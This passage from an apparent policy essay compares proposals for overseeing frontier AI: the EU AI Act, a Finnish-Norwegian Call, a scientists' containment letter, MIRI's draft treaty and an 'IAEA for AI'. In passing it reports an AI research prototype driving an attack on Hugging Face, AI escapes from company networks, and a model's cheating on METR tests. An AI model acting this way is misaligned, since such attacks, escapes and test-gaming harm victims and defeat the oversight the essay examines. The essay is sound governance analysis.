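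### The European exception

The EU AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The European Commission, of which the Office is part, can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

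The same institution thus investigates, decides what the law requires and imposes the penalty. The EU's Court of Justice protects companies by cancelling or reducing fines where necessary. No court has comparable authority over states that distrust each other, so dividing these functions among different organs matters more in a treaty.

The Office's powers also depend on a model reaching the European market, so a developer that doesn't want the Office to test a model can choose not to sell it there. The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. According to OpenAI, the model that mainly drove the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. A developer in that position could at least argue that the Act's duties don't apply.

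The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October 2026 that the AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Her claim seems too confident if the most dangerous model has not been put on sale. The Act also excludes military uses and gives the EU's AI Office no authority over a secret government project in another country.

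### What the leaders' Call leaves open

On 21 September 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched an appeal, which the Finnish presidency published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They ask companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. According to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), they also ask UN members to consider setting up an institution that would write standards, "enable verification" and call governments together once AI passes certain levels of capability.

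The Call does not say who would decide that a model has crossed a threshold. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how cheating was scored, so one government could consider a threshold crossed while another did not. If states meet only after everyone agrees, a developer's government can prevent the meeting by disputing the test. A simple solution would be to let any member, or the institution's own staff, call a meeting when they have reason to think a model has crossed the threshold.

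"Enable verification" is also vague. It could mean sending inspectors or only helping governments that send their own. The Call gives nobody the task of correcting a breach. It provides for convening states but leaves open what they will do when they meet.

Some of this vagueness was probably necessary to get the signatures. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders endorsed the Call, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany and South Africa. But neither the United States nor China endorsed it, and an institution for verifying frontier AI can't do much without access to those two countries.

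### The scientists' letter

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a more specific proposal. They want an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks, and to keep a register of significant security incidents that would eventually become public. They also say developers should at first keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks and under independent oversight, because voluntary commitments aren't enough.

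Setting a standard is the creative part of interpretation, because someone has to decide what adequate containment means. The report describes no power for the body to check whether a laboratory meets the standard, declare that it doesn't, or act on a failure. The letter leaves that more formal system for governments to work out.

The register would mostly collect facts that companies chose to send. It would probably work better for an attack with an outside victim, who could also report it, than for an escape that a company noticed and stopped on its own network. The body could rely less on companies' choices by accepting reports from employees and victims and then asking the company to explain.

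A reporting system may be the easiest part of an agreement to negotiate. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention requiring them to notify each other of nuclear accidents that might affect other countries. Chernobyl had made the danger of not reporting an accident obvious to all of them, and they could notify each other without opening their reactors to inspectors.

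### Judge and party in the MIRI draft

MIRI's draft treaty, whose limits on training runs make it much stricter than the other proposals, assigns all three functions. A Coalition Technical Body collects information and coordinates monitoring. An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, approves challenge inspections and decides whether a party has violated the agreement. If it finds a violation, the Council can require more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

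The Council decides by consensus, and the draft does not require an accused member to stand aside. If the United States accused China, a finding against China would therefore apparently need China's consent. Under a consensus rule, the IAEA's Board could not have found Iran in non-compliance.

Scher and colleagues borrowed much of this system from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but some of their changes weaken it. The Convention requires a vote to stop a challenge inspection, whereas the draft requires the whole Council to agree before one can start. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection of themselves, while a country without a seat on the Council has no such veto. The draft also limits these inspections to 20 per country each year and lets the inspected state approve the inspectors. Once the Council approves an inspection, the state must open the site within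 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime.

Scher and colleagues also say the Convention gives its Executive Council the power to recommend sanctions, but Article XII gives that power to the Conference, where every member has a vote. The draft has no such conference, so all the other parties would have to follow the agreement without voting on findings or remedies.

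Scher and colleagues defend their draft by arguing that no agreement can work unless both leading AI powers want it to, and that neither is likely to accept being outvoted. The draft therefore lets each power gather facts even if the Council is deadlocked. The technical body must give both governments everything it collects, unfiltered, and both also run their own verification. The draft also protects whistleblowers, cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop them from reporting, and promises them asylum.

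This gives each government the evidence to reach its own conclusion, and the draft also lets each government act on that conclusion. Any party with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement may take Protective Actions, which range from sabotaging computers to destroying data centres by military force. It should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first, except in an emergency. The Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards, and if the state that acted is a member, it has a veto there too. The other parties promise not to treat a justified action as a provocation or to retaliate against it.

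The draft therefore lacks the function of making impartial findings about the two most important parties. A state that bombs a rival's data centre decides for itself whether its evidence was credible. A promise made years earlier seems unlikely to make a nuclear-armed rival accept that decision.

Scher and colleagues reply that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security. They hope the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling. But waiting makes sense only if a ruling is likely, and the consensus rule makes one unlikely in these cases. The draft could let the technical body publish its factual findings within days, without a vote. Both governments would keep their veto over penalties, but other states would have findings to consider besides the accuser's claims.

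### An "IAEA for AI"?

In May 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably eventually need something like the IAEA for efforts to build superintelligence. Guterres supported a similar idea the next month. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre also compared the institution described in the Call to the IAEA.

Supporters can point out that the IAEA's staff work in countries that distrust each other, and that its reports give smaller states information their own intelligence services could not get. The agency began work in 1957, thirteen years before the NPT took effect and before governments had agreed on most of the rules it now verifies. At first it inspected only particular facilities and materials. An AI agency might similarly start with standards and incident reports and take on inspections later. The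 MIRI draft also includes a gradual route that begins with confidence-building measures.

Donald Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". He objects to the loss of national control, and that objection would apply to almost any version of the agency that could make findings about American companies. Other critics doubt the comparison on technical grounds, and Hatz's review covers their main points about private developers and AI's many ordinary uses.

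A stronger objection is that an AI agency would have to persuade the leading AI powers to accept more intrusive inspections than they accept for their nuclear programmes. The NPT requires comprehensive safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France voluntarily let the IAEA inspect some civilian facilities but exclude their weapons programmes. An AI agency that gave the leading AI powers the same exemption would miss most of the dangerous training.

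States accepted inspections by the early IAEA partly in return for reactors, fuel and technical help. An AI agency could similarly offer access to computing power, which would appeal to countries that have few chips. The United States and China already have computing power, so the agency could mainly offer them assurance about each other's compliance.

People who want an "IAEA for AI" may also have different parts of the IAEA in mind. Its safeguards inspectors verify that states meet their legal obligations. Another part of the agency works on the safety of nuclear plants, publishing mostly advisory standards and sending teams of experts to review plants when governments invite them. The scientists' proposal and much of the Call resemble this safety work, whereas the MIRI draft is closer to safeguards backed by military force.

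An agency modelled on the safety work could start without the United States or China as members, by agreeing on containment standards and analysing incidents that companies or victims report. It could do little about a secret training run without a treaty limiting such runs and the consent of the states most able to carry them out.
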